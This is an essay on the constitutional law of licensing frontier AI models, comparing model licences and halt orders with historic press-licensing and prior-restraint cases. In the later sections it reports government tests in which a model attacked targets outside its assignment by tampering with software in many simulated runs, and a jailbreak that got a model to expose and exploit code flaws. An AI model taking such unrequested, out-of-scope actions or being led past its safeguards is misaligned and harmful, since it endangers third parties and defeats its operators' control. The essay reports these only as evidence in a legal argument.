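# Pre-deployment licensing of frontier AI models and the prior-restraint doctrine

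## Model licences and prior restraints: the background

A pre-deployment licence for an AI model is official permission that the law requires a company to obtain before releasing the model. Several US proposals would require one for the most capable models. The main constitutional obstacle to these proposals is the First Amendment, which bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. American courts allow many rules about speech but are most hostile to prior restraints, which are government rules or orders that forbid expression before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Requiring a permit to print a newspaper is a prior restraint, but requiring one to fly a new type of aircraft is not, because flying is not speech. Lawyers disagree about which of these a model licence resembles.

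### Frontier models and the two ways to release them

The proposals target frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) included danger in their definition in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early white paper by authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks. They defined a frontier model as a highly capable general model that *could* pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert make a chemical weapon. They chose "could" deliberately because many of the safeguards they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous.

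A licensing regulator needs something to measure in advance. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with the amount of computation used in training, and laws often define frontier models that way. They conceded that their definition was not precise enough for a statute, and that better data or algorithms can also produce a leading model.

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. After training, the company can release the model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and offer a hosted service through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

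A company that hosts its model can refuse requests, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. It gives up that control if it publishes the weights, since copies spread and users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. A government that discovers a danger after release can therefore still act on a hosted model but has little control over published weights, which is a large part of the argument for acting before release. A court may also view the two kinds of release differently, because publishing weights means handing over a file, while a hosted service answers people's questions.

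### Four kinds of rule

Rules for frontier models come in several strengths, and the constitutional argument changes with the strength.

A *licence to train* forbids a company to begin a large training run until an official approves. The official can examine only a plan, because the model does not yet exist. A *licence to release* lets the company build the model but not offer it to others without approval. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal paper by two researchers at AI-safety organisations, describes three points at which approval could be required: training, publication of the weights, and access through an API. Nuclear power is a precedent for requiring approval in stages, since the builder of a reactor needs approval both to construct it and to operate it.

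A *duty to disclose or submit to tests* requires a company to provide information by registering its training run, reporting what it found, or handing the model to outside testers. The company may then release the model whatever officials think of the results. Anderljung and colleagues discussed registration and reporting as ways to let regulators see what companies are doing, and discussed licences separately, as one way to make companies comply with safety standards.

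A *halt order* stops the development, release or use of a particular model where no general approval requirement exists. Mark and Scher similarly contrast emergency powers, which a government might use once the danger has arrived, with approval rules, which are meant to prevent it.

If the government does nothing, a company cannot release its model under a licensing requirement, but it can under a disclosure duty or a halt power. This distinction can blur in practice. A duty to test works much like a licence if the law makes the company wait for the testers to finish and sets them no deadline. Companies may also wait for official consent even though no law requires a licence, which is known as de facto licensing.

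### The licensing of the English press

American hostility to requiring permission in advance comes from England. Thomas Emerson recounts in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955) that royal proclamations, decrees of the Star Chamber (a royal court) and acts of Parliament controlled the printing trade there for almost two centuries. The last of these schemes was the Licensing Act of 1662, printed in *Statutes of the Realm* as *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*.

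Under the Act, no private person could print a book or pamphlet until he had entered it in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of the book trade, and an official had licensed it. The Lord Chancellor and the chief judges were responsible for law books, the Secretaries of State for history and politics, and the Earl Marshal for heraldry. Almost everything else, including medicine and philosophy, went to the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London, or to the heads of the universities for books printed there. The licenser had to certify that the work contained nothing against the Christian faith or the government, and he kept a copy so that the printer could not change the text afterwards. The Act also cut the number of master printers to twenty, apart from those of the King and the universities, and required anyone setting up a press to notify the Company first.

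The Licensing Act lapsed in 1679, was revived in 1685 and finally expired in May 1695, after the House of Commons refused to renew it. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*, finds that the objections were mostly commercial rather than about free speech, and Emerson agrees. The Commons journal for 17 April 1695 lists eighteen reasons, which mainly concern matters such as the Stationers' monopoly over the classical authors and the rule that foreign books could enter only through London.

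Some of the complaints nonetheless resemble modern arguments against licensing. The Act banned "offensive" books without specifying which books were offensive, so the meaning would change with whoever held power. It set no deadline for inspecting imported books, so an importer could be ruined while his stock rotted at the custom-house. It fixed no fee for a licence, which left room for extortion. The House added that the common law could already punish the writers of seditious books without licensing.

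Emerson notes that common-law prosecutions for seditious libel, the crime of publishing attacks on the government, became more frequent and more severe after licensing ended. But publishers no longer needed approval before printing, and according to an essay from the publisher Gale, the number of newspapers grew, with the *Post Boy* and the *Flying Post* among the new titles of 1695.

William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69) shaped legal thinking in Britain and America, turned this state of affairs into a principle. In a passage that the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprints in *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel*, he wrote that the liberty of the press consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications", and not in freedom from punishment after publication. He argued that a licenser becomes the "arbitrary and infallible judge"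 of every disputed point in learning, religion and government. This liberty was narrow, since on Blackstone's account the truth of a statement did not matter in a criminal prosecution for libel.

Some early readers thought that the First Amendment, ratified in 1791, protected only against prior restraints on publication. American courts have since extended it to many punishments imposed after publication, but protection against prior restraint remains central. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court described English press licensing as the "core abuse" against which the amendment was directed.

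### Why permission in advance has the worse name

If a government may punish a publication, it is not obvious why blocking it beforehand should be more serious. Emerson gave the fullest answer of his time, based largely on who has to act and who decides.

Under a licensing system, a work does not appear if the official refuses, delays or never reaches the application, and it may be out of date by the time he decides. In Emerson's account, a licenser can suppress a work with "a simple stroke of the pen". If the government can only punish after publication, it must decide whether a prosecution is worth the staff, money and time. Licensing also covers everything in its field, harmless or harmful, whereas a prosecutor deals only with the cases that come to his notice.

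A licensing decision belongs to an official whose job is to find things to stop. Emerson thought that censors tend towards excess partly because of their own attitudes and impulses, and partly because of their position, in which their careers depend on what they catch and the people who demand suppression are more aggressive than the scattered supporters of free expression. Benno Schmidt, in *Prior Restraint and Censorship*, adds that officials in systems of wholesale review tend to suppress material when in doubt. These claims rest on history and common experience, and Emerson admitted that nobody seemed to have adequately studied how licensers think.

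Under a licensing system, an official decides whether a work may be published, without a jury. The applicant loses the presumption of innocence, the strict rules of evidence and the prosecution's heavy burden of proof that protect a criminal defendant. A court that later reviews a refusal tends to defer to the official's expertise. If the applicant publishes anyway, the trial concerns only whether he had permission. Under the same rule for AI, a developer who released a model without a licence would be guilty even if the model was perfectly safe.

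A serious argument for licensing is that it gives certainty. A publisher with a licence knows he will not be punished, and some publishers have preferred licensing for that reason. Emerson replied that what suits a cautious publisher does not necessarily suit the public, which loses the work of bolder people who would have taken the risk. He conceded that ruthless punishment after publication can silence more speech than a mild licensing system, but he argued that licensing usually silences more in an open society. Other scholars of his day thought the whole distinction between prior restraint and later punishment overrated.

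### Which rules count as restraints, and how courts test them

Emerson sorted prior restraints into four forms, and three of them line up roughly with the rules for AI models, supposing for the moment that a model is speech. Advance approval by an executive official corresponds to a licence. An injunction, in which a judge forbids a publication, is the nearest relative of a halt order, though a halt order may come from an agency. A statute that makes speech unlawful until the speaker has met certain conditions, such as registering as a lobbyist, resembles a duty to disclose. (The remaining form covers indirect pressure, such as political tests for holding office.)

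Lawyers now often divide prior restraints into classic and administrative ones. A classic prior restraint is an order or statute that forbids a particular publication, like the Minnesota law against "scandalous" newspapers that the U.S. Supreme Court struck down in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). An administrative prior restraint is a permit scheme under which an official must approve expression first, as film boards once did. Despite the names, the permit scheme is the older of the two. The difference matters because courts have allowed some permit schemes with strict enough procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the film censor and required a quick route to a judge. Mark and Scher, who favour licences for releasing models, argue that these would count as permit schemes and would probably survive, but their view is disputed.

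A rule is also either content-based, if it applies because of what someone expresses, or content-neutral, if it applies regardless. A ban on election posters is content-based, while a ban on all posters above a certain size is content-neutral. Licensing rules for AI models are hard to classify. A licence requirement based on the amount of computation used in training seems to ignore content. But if an official refuses the licence because the model will explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal seems to depend on what the model would tell people.

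How closely a court reviews a rule usually depends on whether the rule is content-based or content-neutral. Content-based rules generally face strict scrutiny, and few pass, because the government must show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny, a test that many rules pass. It requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a rule that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

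Even a neutral permit rule needs adequate standards and effective review by a court. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Thomas et al. v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that an official with too much latitude may favour or disfavour speech because of its content. Lawyers call this problem unbridled discretion, and the Commons' complaint about "offensive" books was much the same.

### Three questions for every case

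A model that the government licenses includes algorithms, weights, and the text it produces for a user, and some of these might count as speech while others might not. Mark and Scher, for example, think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms and the text that people use a model to create, but not the weights.

The question is whether a model licence restrains speech or regulates a product that happens to involve speech. Governments license drugs, aircraft and reactors without raising First Amendment problems, although all of them involve words. If a model licence is the same kind of rule, the government needs little more than a reasonable basis for it.

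If the rule is a prior restraint, the danger could justify it only if that danger were grave and close enough to support stopping a particular release. The procedure could justify it only if the official had clear standards and a deadline, and the company got a prompt hearing before a judge.

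## Near v. Minnesota, the Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb article

The test for a classic prior restraint, and so for an order forbidding a company to release one named AI model, comes mainly from three cases. The Supreme Court sided with the publishers in Near v. Minnesota, about a scandal sheet, and in the Pentagon Papers case, about a secret history of the Vietnam War. In the third case, a trial judge blocked a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

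### The Saturday Press

In the autumn of 1927 Jay Near and Howard Guilford published nine issues of a Minneapolis weekly, the *Saturday Press*. Its articles, some crudely antisemitic, alleged that a Jewish gangster ran the city's gambling, bootlegging and racketeering and that the chief of police took part in graft. They accused the county attorney, Floyd Olson, of knowing about this and doing too little. Gangsters shot Guilford after the first issue appeared.

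Olson sued under a 1925 Minnesota law that made regularly publishing a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper a public nuisance. A judge could close such a paper and permanently forbid its publishers to produce another like it. Publishers who disobeyed could be fined up to $1,000 or jailed for up to a year for contempt of court. The burden was on the publisher to prove that the articles were true and that he had printed them with good motives and for justifiable ends. Near offered no evidence, and the trial judge forbade him to publish any newspaper of that kind under any name.

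In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes tested the law by its practical effect and gave no weight to the word "nuisance". Officials could bring a publisher before a judge, who would suppress his paper unless he proved that its charges were true and that his motives were good. Hughes called this "the essence of censorship". He reasoned that if a legislature could demand such proof after nine issues, it could also demand it before the first, and could let an administrator decide. Officials defamed by the paper could still sue for libel. Hughes accepted that scandal can provoke violence but thought a power to prevent publication would do greater harm.

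Chief Justice Hughes also conceded that the protection has limits in "exceptional cases". A government at war may stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of troops, and may prevent actual obstruction of recruiting. It may also act against obscene publications and incitement to violence or to the forcible overthrow of the government. None of these exceptions applied to Near, so the decision did not depend on them. Later judges have still reasoned from the list, especially the troopship example.

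Justice Pierce Butler wrote the dissent, joined by Justices Van Devanter, McReynolds and Sutherland (*Press Freedoms*, Oregon State University casebook). He argued that the case did not involve a prior restraint, because the licensers Blackstone condemned had controlled the press in advance, whereas the Minnesota judge had acted after a trial on nine published issues. The same argument would support an order withdrawing an AI model once a court had heard what the model had done. The majority rejected Butler's argument in 1931 because the injunction governed what Near would print next.

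Butler added that libel law gives no real protection against an insolvent publisher. This worry applies more strongly to AI, because no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so the threat of damages may not make companies careful enough.

### The Pentagon Papers

In 1971 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* obtained a classified 47-volume history of American decision-making on Vietnam up to 1968, which someone had taken from the government without permission. The *Times* studied it for three to four months and then began to publish. The government asked the courts to stop both newspapers.

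In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three, four days after oral argument. The justices wrote in a joint opinion that any system of prior restraint comes to the Court with "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity". A judge therefore starts by assuming that the restraint is unlawful, and the government must prove otherwise, which the Court held it had not done.

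The joint opinion did not say what proof would justify an injunction. All nine justices also wrote separately, and lawyers take the test from those opinions. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the government could never stop the press from publishing news. William Brennan would allow an injunction only on proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. He suggested that a court might also block publication of information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, even in peacetime. He would not accept "surmise or conjecture" about what might happen, and he thought even a temporary order, issued while a court studied the evidence, had to meet the same standard.

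Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, wrote what has become the usual test. He believed the government was right that some of the documents should stay secret, but he voted against it because he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Serious harm was therefore not enough to justify blocking publication. White also voted for the newspapers, although he was confident that publication would do substantial damage to the public interest.

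White and Thurgood Marshall also relied on the lack of a statute authorising injunctions against newspapers. Congress had made it a crime to disclose certain secrets, but in 1917 it had rejected a proposal to let the president ban the publication of defence information in an emergency. Stewart joined White's opinion, so three of the six votes for the newspapers rested partly on this point. A president who tried to block an AI model on inherent authority alone would face the same objection. An order under a specific act of Congress would avoid it, although the government would still have to prove the danger.

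White also doubted that an injunction would prevent much harm, because the newspapers had already printed part of the history and many people had access to the rest.

The dissenters would have deferred far more to the government. John Harlan thought a judge should check that the dispute concerned foreign relations and that the responsible cabinet secretary had personally considered the danger, but should not decide for himself how dangerous publication would be. Chief Justice Warren Burger complained that the case had moved so fast that every judge involved was ignorant of some of the facts. A court that had only a few days to read a laboratory's test results on an unreleased model would be in much the same position.

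### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. The article described how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine maintained that any diligent person could find the same facts in public sources. Its editors wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of a debate they ought to be having.

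The managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were "restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a category that includes all data on the design of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. They offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined, and the government sued.

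On 26 March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing the article's technical passages but left it free to print the rest. He thought the article could help a medium-sized nation build a hydrogen bomb sooner by steering it away from dead ends, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. As an example of how much one idea can matter, he described an error French physicists made in the late 1930s. They failed to take full account of how a nuclear chain reaction multiplies, and for about a year no other nuclear physicist noticed.

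Judge Warren based his main argument on a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but people can repeal bad laws and correct a judge's errors, whereas wrongly letting it publish might lead to thermonuclear war, which would be irreversible. He compared the technical passages to troop movements in wartime, which placed them within Hughes's exceptions, and found that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were history and no statute had covered them, while the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed the government to seek an injunction.

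Warren applied Stewart's test loosely. Stewart had required harm that would "surely" result from publication, but Warren found only that the article "could" help another country. Publication would not soon lead to a bomb either. Its only immediate effect would be the loss of the secret, which would speed up foreign weapons programmes by some unknown amount.

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. Its lawyers had learned that two secret government reports had been declassified by mistake and, by their account, had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos Scientific Library for several years. The government admitted that one of the reports contained the three concepts it regarded as the essential secret of the bomb. Newspapers and magazines had also printed partial accounts. Warren (1979) refused on 15 June. Officials had removed the reports when they discovered the mistake,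 and he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. He held that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain. He also found that the press accounts were vague and speculative, and that only Morland had explained all three concepts accurately in one place.

In September another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter about the bomb by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer and amateur expert. The letter included a diagram and a list of key components. The Justice Department gave up its case the next day and dropped its action against a student newspaper in Berkeley, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The department considered the case moot but kept open the possibility of criminal charges. On 1 October the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal.

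Warren's decision is therefore the government's best precedent, but it is a weak one because no higher court reviewed it and no other judge has to follow it.

### An order against one named model

Suppose a federal agency, authorized by Congress, forbids the release of a particular model, and a court treats releasing a model as speech, which is a separate dispute. The order would resemble the injunction against Near, since it bars a named company from releasing a named product to the public. The more lenient rules for permit schemes would not obviously apply, because they assume a standing procedure that treats all applicants alike.

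Mark and Scher apply Stewart's test to the classification of AI research. They think classification would be a classic prior restraint, and that its defenders might have to convince a court that misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An agency that blocks a model has to make a similar case, but it can cite tests of that model.

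The closest real case came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, quotes the company saying that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Brennan wrote in 1971 that "mere conclusions" could never justify a restraint, so a letter without details would be a poor basis for defending such an order in court.

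The government could have offered more than that later in 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger on its own scale. Later that month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, in 29.2% of simulated runs the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, by tampering with software that others relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

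### Whether a probability of catastrophe is immediate

Stewart's test concerns both how likely the harm is and how soon it will come. On likelihood, his word "surely" and Warren's "disparity of risk" lead to very different results, which a little arithmetic makes plain. Let *p* be the probability that releasing a model causes a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of blocking a model that was in fact safe. Warren did not write a formula, but his reasoning amounts to blocking the release whenever

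*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

If a judge weighs the probability of harm, *p*, against its size, *L*, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is enough to justify a ban when the catastrophe would be a million times worse than a mistaken ban. The larger the imagined disaster, the less evidence the government needs, until the heavy presumption against prior restraints has no effect. Stewart's test, taken literally, requires *p* to be close to 1 however large *L* is. A judge applying it would have to allow a publication that had an even chance of killing millions of people, and few judges would do so.

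A court would probably settle somewhere between these two. Brennan objected that the government's claims rested on "surmise or conjecture" about what "could" or "might" happen, which suggests that a measured risk of one in ten, with a known way for the harm to occur, is better evidence than an expert's hunch that the risk is one in two. On this approach, repeated tests in which a model broke into well-defended systems might justify stopping it, but a general estimate of the chance that AI will end in disaster would not.

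The Institute's 29.2% measures how often the model carried out an attack in a simulation with the filters off. That is strong evidence of what the model can do, but it is not a value for *p*. To derive a probability of catastrophe from it, the government would have to estimate how often users could get past the filters, how well real defences would hold up, and how much damage a successful attack would do.

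Whether the harm is immediate depends largely on how the company releases the model. Publishing the weights is as final as printing Hansen's letter was. An attack may come months later, but once the weights are public, no one can prevent it by controlling the model. Warren accepted this kind of immediacy, although Brennan and Stewart probably meant something quicker. A company can still correct a hosted service, so the government would have to show that the damage would be done before anyone noticed.

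### Whether harm through a user's choice is direct

A chatbot's explanation of how to attack a power station causes harm only if someone asks for it, gets past the safeguards and carries out the plan. A developer would argue that the harm is therefore indirect, because it depends on that person's decision.

The troopship example makes that argument hard to sustain in its simplest form. Printing a sailing date leads to a sunk ship only if an enemy commander reads it and decides to attack, yet Hughes thought no one would question the government's power to stop the newspaper. In the hydrogen bomb case, a foreign government would have had to decide to build the weapon and then to use it. A harm can therefore count as direct even if it depends on someone else's choice.

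It is easier to predict what an enemy will do with a troopship's sailing date than what a chatbot's users will do with its answers. In wartime, the enemy wants to sink the ship and lacks only the date. A frontier model has many users, most of whom want help with things like homework or computer code, and the government would be guessing that one of them has the motive and skill to use the dangerous answer. Its case is stronger if it can name groups already trying to carry out such attacks and show that the model would supply what they lack.

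The Institute's tests raise the possibility that a model will attack targets nobody told it to attack. No user would then have chosen the harm, and the release would lead to damage more directly. But the government may then prefer to argue that the release is not speech at all, since breaking into a computer is an act whoever or whatever does it. The developer would answer that the order still bans everything else the model can produce.

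### Whether comparable models defeat the order

Once the same information is available elsewhere, an injunction punishes one publisher without protecting anyone. White made a version of this point in 1971, and the hydrogen bomb case ended for this reason. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog identifies a similar principle in American export rules, which exempt software that has already been widely disseminated, and links this exemption to the First Amendment value of free access to information.

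Partial availability did not help the magazine in June 1979, however. Warren asked whether anyone else had published the same material with the same accuracy and completeness, and he did not count scattered hints. Applied to AI, his approach would mean comparing what models enable people to do. A rival model that performs equally well on general benchmarks would not defeat the order if it were much worse at breaking into computers. A government would use evidence like the difference between 29.2% and 6.3% in the Institute's simulations to show that a new model adds a danger not already on the market.

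Comparable models weaken the case for an order only if they are also available in a comparable form. If a rival offers an equally dangerous model as a hosted service with strong filters, the government can still stop the first company from publishing weights that anyone could run without filters. But if the weights of an equally capable model are already public, the order is in the same position as the injunction after Hansen's letter. Competitors often catch up within months, so an order that was justified when issued may soon stop being justified, and a court would have reason to insist on an expiry date or regular review.

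### The best case for each side

The government's best case would be against publishing a model's weights, under a statute as specific as the Atomic Energy Act. The agency would show a judge, in private if necessary, that the model can do something no available model can, that identified attackers want to do it, and that nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The order would bar only publication of the weights, and the company could still offer a filtered service, just as Warren left the magazine free to print most of its article. Punishment after release, the usual remedy in First Amendment cases, would come too late to help the victims and could not make the company pay for all the damage.

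The developer would reply that the government has proved only a capability. The Institute tested a version without filters, whereas OpenAI stated that the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. The agency could require such filters instead of banning the model. According to the law firm Steptoe, the order in the June 2026 case rested on a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that made the model point out security flaws in code and in one instance show how to exploit a flaw. Programmers look for flaws in order to fix them, so this evidence falls far short of the troopship example in Near. Banning the whole model would also suppress a vast amount of harmless material to block a small dangerous part. The only decision that supports the government was never reviewed on appeal.

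For a hosted model with working safeguards, the developer has the better argument, because the company can correct mistakes and the government has a milder remedy. Published weights are a closer case. If tests showed that a model gave attackers a large new advantage, a judge might well reason as Warren did, even though the evidence would fall short of Stewart's requirement that harm "surely" result.

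Timing could matter more than either argument. Warren's preliminary injunction was meant to last only until a full trial, but it kept the article out of print for almost six months. A frontier model can lose much of its commercial value in that time, so a company might lose its market even if it wins in court. Brennan wanted the government to prove its case before it obtained even a temporary order, and an AI developer would have good reason to insist on the same rule.

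## Freedman v. Maryland and the licensing of films, newsracks and parks

An order against one named model would have to meet the tests from the Pentagon Papers case, but a law requiring every frontier developer to apply for a licence would fall under a different line of precedents. American officials have long issued permits for activities that involve speech, such as parades, film screenings and the sale of newspapers on the street. The Supreme Court has struck down some of these schemes and upheld others, mostly according to how much freedom they leave the official and how quickly an applicant can reach a judge.

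### Leaflets in Georgia

The city of Griffin, Georgia, made it an offence to distribute "literature of any kind" without written permission from the city manager. Alma Lovell, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious pamphlets without a permit because she believed that applying for one would be disobedience to God. The city court sentenced her to fifty days in jail unless she paid a fifty-dollar fine.

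In *Lovell v. Griffin* (1938), a unanimous Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Chief Justice Hughes, who had written *Near* seven years earlier, compared the ordinance to the press licensing that John Milton had attacked in the 1640s. The ordinance covered all literature, at every time and place, and gave the city manager no standard for deciding. The Court would have treated a rule against littering or blocking the pavement differently.

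Hughes held that the Constitution protects circulation as much as publication, since a pamphlet is of little use if nobody may hand it out. If releasing a model is speech, a government therefore could not defend a release licence by arguing that the company was free to build the model and use it privately.

He also held that Lovell could challenge the ordinance even though she had never applied for a permit. A developer prosecuted for releasing a model without a licence could likewise argue that the licensing law was void, whether or not the office would have approved the model. But it could not safely disobey a judge's order and challenge the order afterwards. In *Walker v. Birmingham* (1967), the Court upheld contempt convictions of civil rights marchers who had ignored an injunction instead of first asking a court to lift it.

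### The Maryland film board

Maryland banned showing any film that its State Board of Censors had not approved. The board had to license films that were "moral and proper" and reject those that were obscene, or that in its judgment tended to corrupt morals or incite to crime. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but its courts convicted him anyway.

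In *Times Film Corp. v. Chicago* (1961), the Supreme Court had refused to recognise an absolute right to show every film at least once, so Freedman challenged Maryland's procedure rather than film licensing itself. The board had no deadline for its decisions. If it rejected a film, the exhibitor had to take the board to court and could not show the film in the meantime. In the only reported case showing how long this took, the exhibitor waited four months for a first ruling and six for a final victory.

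In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), Justice William Brennan wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that a state may require exhibitors to submit films in advance only under three safeguards. First, the censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film, which in practice meant proving it obscene. Second, the censor must either issue the licence or go to court to stop the film within a "specified brief period", and any temporary ban must last only for the shortest fixed time a judge needs to decide properly. Third, the procedure must assure a prompt final court decision. Maryland's law had none of these safeguards, so the Court reversed Freedman's conviction. His case had taken two years to reach the Court, according to *Freedman v. Maryland*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University.

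Brennan reasoned, citing Emerson, that a censor was likely to be less sensitive to free expression than an independent court. An exhibitor with one film at stake would rarely pay for long litigation, and the distributor could show the film elsewhere, since only four states and a handful of cities had active censorship laws. A wrong refusal would therefore usually stand. Maryland's highest court had overturned the state board's decision in every reported case, which suggests the board was often wrong.

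Brennan pointed to a New York law on obscene books as a model. It required the judge to hold a hearing within a day of the parties' joining issue and to decide within two days after the hearing ended, and it allowed no ban before the decision. He did not insist on the same timetable for films. Exhibitors book films well ahead, so a state could let them submit a film early enough for the courts to finish before opening night. AI developers also plan releases ahead, so a licensing office could accept a model while the company was still testing it. But companies keep adjusting a model until release, so the office might approve a different version from the one the public received.

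Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black agreed with the result but would have abolished film censorship altogether, however quick the procedure.

### Newsracks and building permits

In Lakewood, Ohio, a suburb of Cleveland, newspapers needed an annual permit from the mayor to place coin-operated newsracks on public pavements. The mayor had to give a reason for refusing, but it was enough to say that the newsrack was not in the public interest. He could also add any conditions he considered "necessary and reasonable". The Cleveland *Plain Dealer* sued without applying for a permit.

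In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Court ruled 4–3 for the newspaper. The mayor issued permits for newsracks and did not review what the newspapers printed, but Justice Brennan still saw a danger of censorship. Newspapers had to renew their permits every year, so the mayor could judge what a paper was likely to print by what it had already printed, and its editors would know this. If he refused a permit, the paper could not prove his motive, because the ordinance contained no standards to compare his decision against. The city asked the Court to presume that the mayor would act in good faith, but Brennan held that the limits on his power had to be explicit in the text, a binding interpretation, or well-established practice.

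A frontier developer would be in a similar position to the *Plain Dealer*. It releases new models regularly and would need the office's approval each time. It also lobbies, criticises government policy, and chooses how its models answer political questions. An official applying a vague standard could punish any of this by finding the next model too risky.

Brennan contrasted newsrack permits with building permits. A city can refuse an unpopular newspaper permission to build a printing plant, but this is a clumsy way to censor because building codes apply to everybody and have little to do with what anyone is about to say. Courts therefore wait for evidence of actual abuse. They allow a challenge to a whole scheme in advance only if the scheme is closely enough connected to expression, or to conduct commonly associated with it, to create a real threat of censorship.

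Supporters of model licensing would like courts to treat a licence like a building permit. A licence that depends on the amount of computation used in training could apply equally to a chatbot, a weather model and a system that controls robots. But most proposals target general-purpose models, which many customers pay for mainly to produce text. A court that regarded the text as speech would probably find the licence closely enough connected to speech to let a developer challenge the scheme before applying.

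Justice Byron White, in dissent, would have allowed such advance challenges only when the licensed activity was itself constitutionally protected. He argued that nobody had a right to put a newsrack on city property, so the newspaper should have had to apply and show that the mayor had treated it unfairly. Under his approach, it would matter much more whether releasing a model is speech.

### Adult bookshops and city parks

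Dallas required a licence for adult bookshops, cinemas and similar businesses. The chief of police had thirty days to decide on an application, but he could not grant a licence until health, fire and building inspectors had approved the premises. The inspectors had no deadline, so an application could wait indefinitely. In *FW/PBS, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1990), the Court held that the city could not enforce this scheme against businesses engaged in expression.

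The justices disagreed about how many of the *Freedman* safeguards applied. Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for three of them, kept the deadline and the right to prompt court review but dropped the requirement that the city go to court and prove its case. She reasoned that the Dallas officials were checking applicants and buildings, not judging particular works, and that an owner whose whole business depends on a licence has good reason to sue, unlike an exhibitor with a single film at stake. Brennan and two others would have kept all the safeguards, so six justices supported at least the first two.

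O'Connor's point about incentives fits the largest AI companies, which have billions of dollars at stake and can afford to sue, but not a university laboratory or a small company that publishes weights for free. For them a refusal would probably be final, as it was for the film exhibitor. Her point about buildings fits neither group well, because a model reviewer examines the product itself.

The Court went further in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required a permit for any event of more than fifty people in a public park. The Park District had 14 days to decide and could extend this by another 14. It could refuse on any of thirteen listed grounds, such as an incomplete application or an earlier booking for the same place, and it had to explain refusals in writing. Campaigners for legalising marijuana, who had received some permits and been refused others, argued that the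 District should have to go to court whenever it refused a permit.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, held that the *Freedman* safeguards did not apply because the District was not censoring speech. None of its grounds for denying a permit concerned what a speaker might say, and a picnic or soccer match of the same size needed a permit too. The ordinance also had the adequate standards and effective court review that even a content-neutral permit rule needs. Scalia considered the listed grounds reasonably specific and objective, including that the event would present "an unreasonable danger" to people's health or safety, which is useful to anyone drafting an AI licence with a similar phrase.

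In the last of these cases, *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts D-4* (2004), an adult bookshop in Colorado challenged a licensing ordinance because it did not guarantee a quick decision from the courts. The city had about forty days to act on an application. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed that such applicants are entitled to a prompt ruling, not only a prompt start to their lawsuit. He still upheld the ordinance, because Colorado's judges could speed up a case under their ordinary rules and he saw no reason to think they would fail to.

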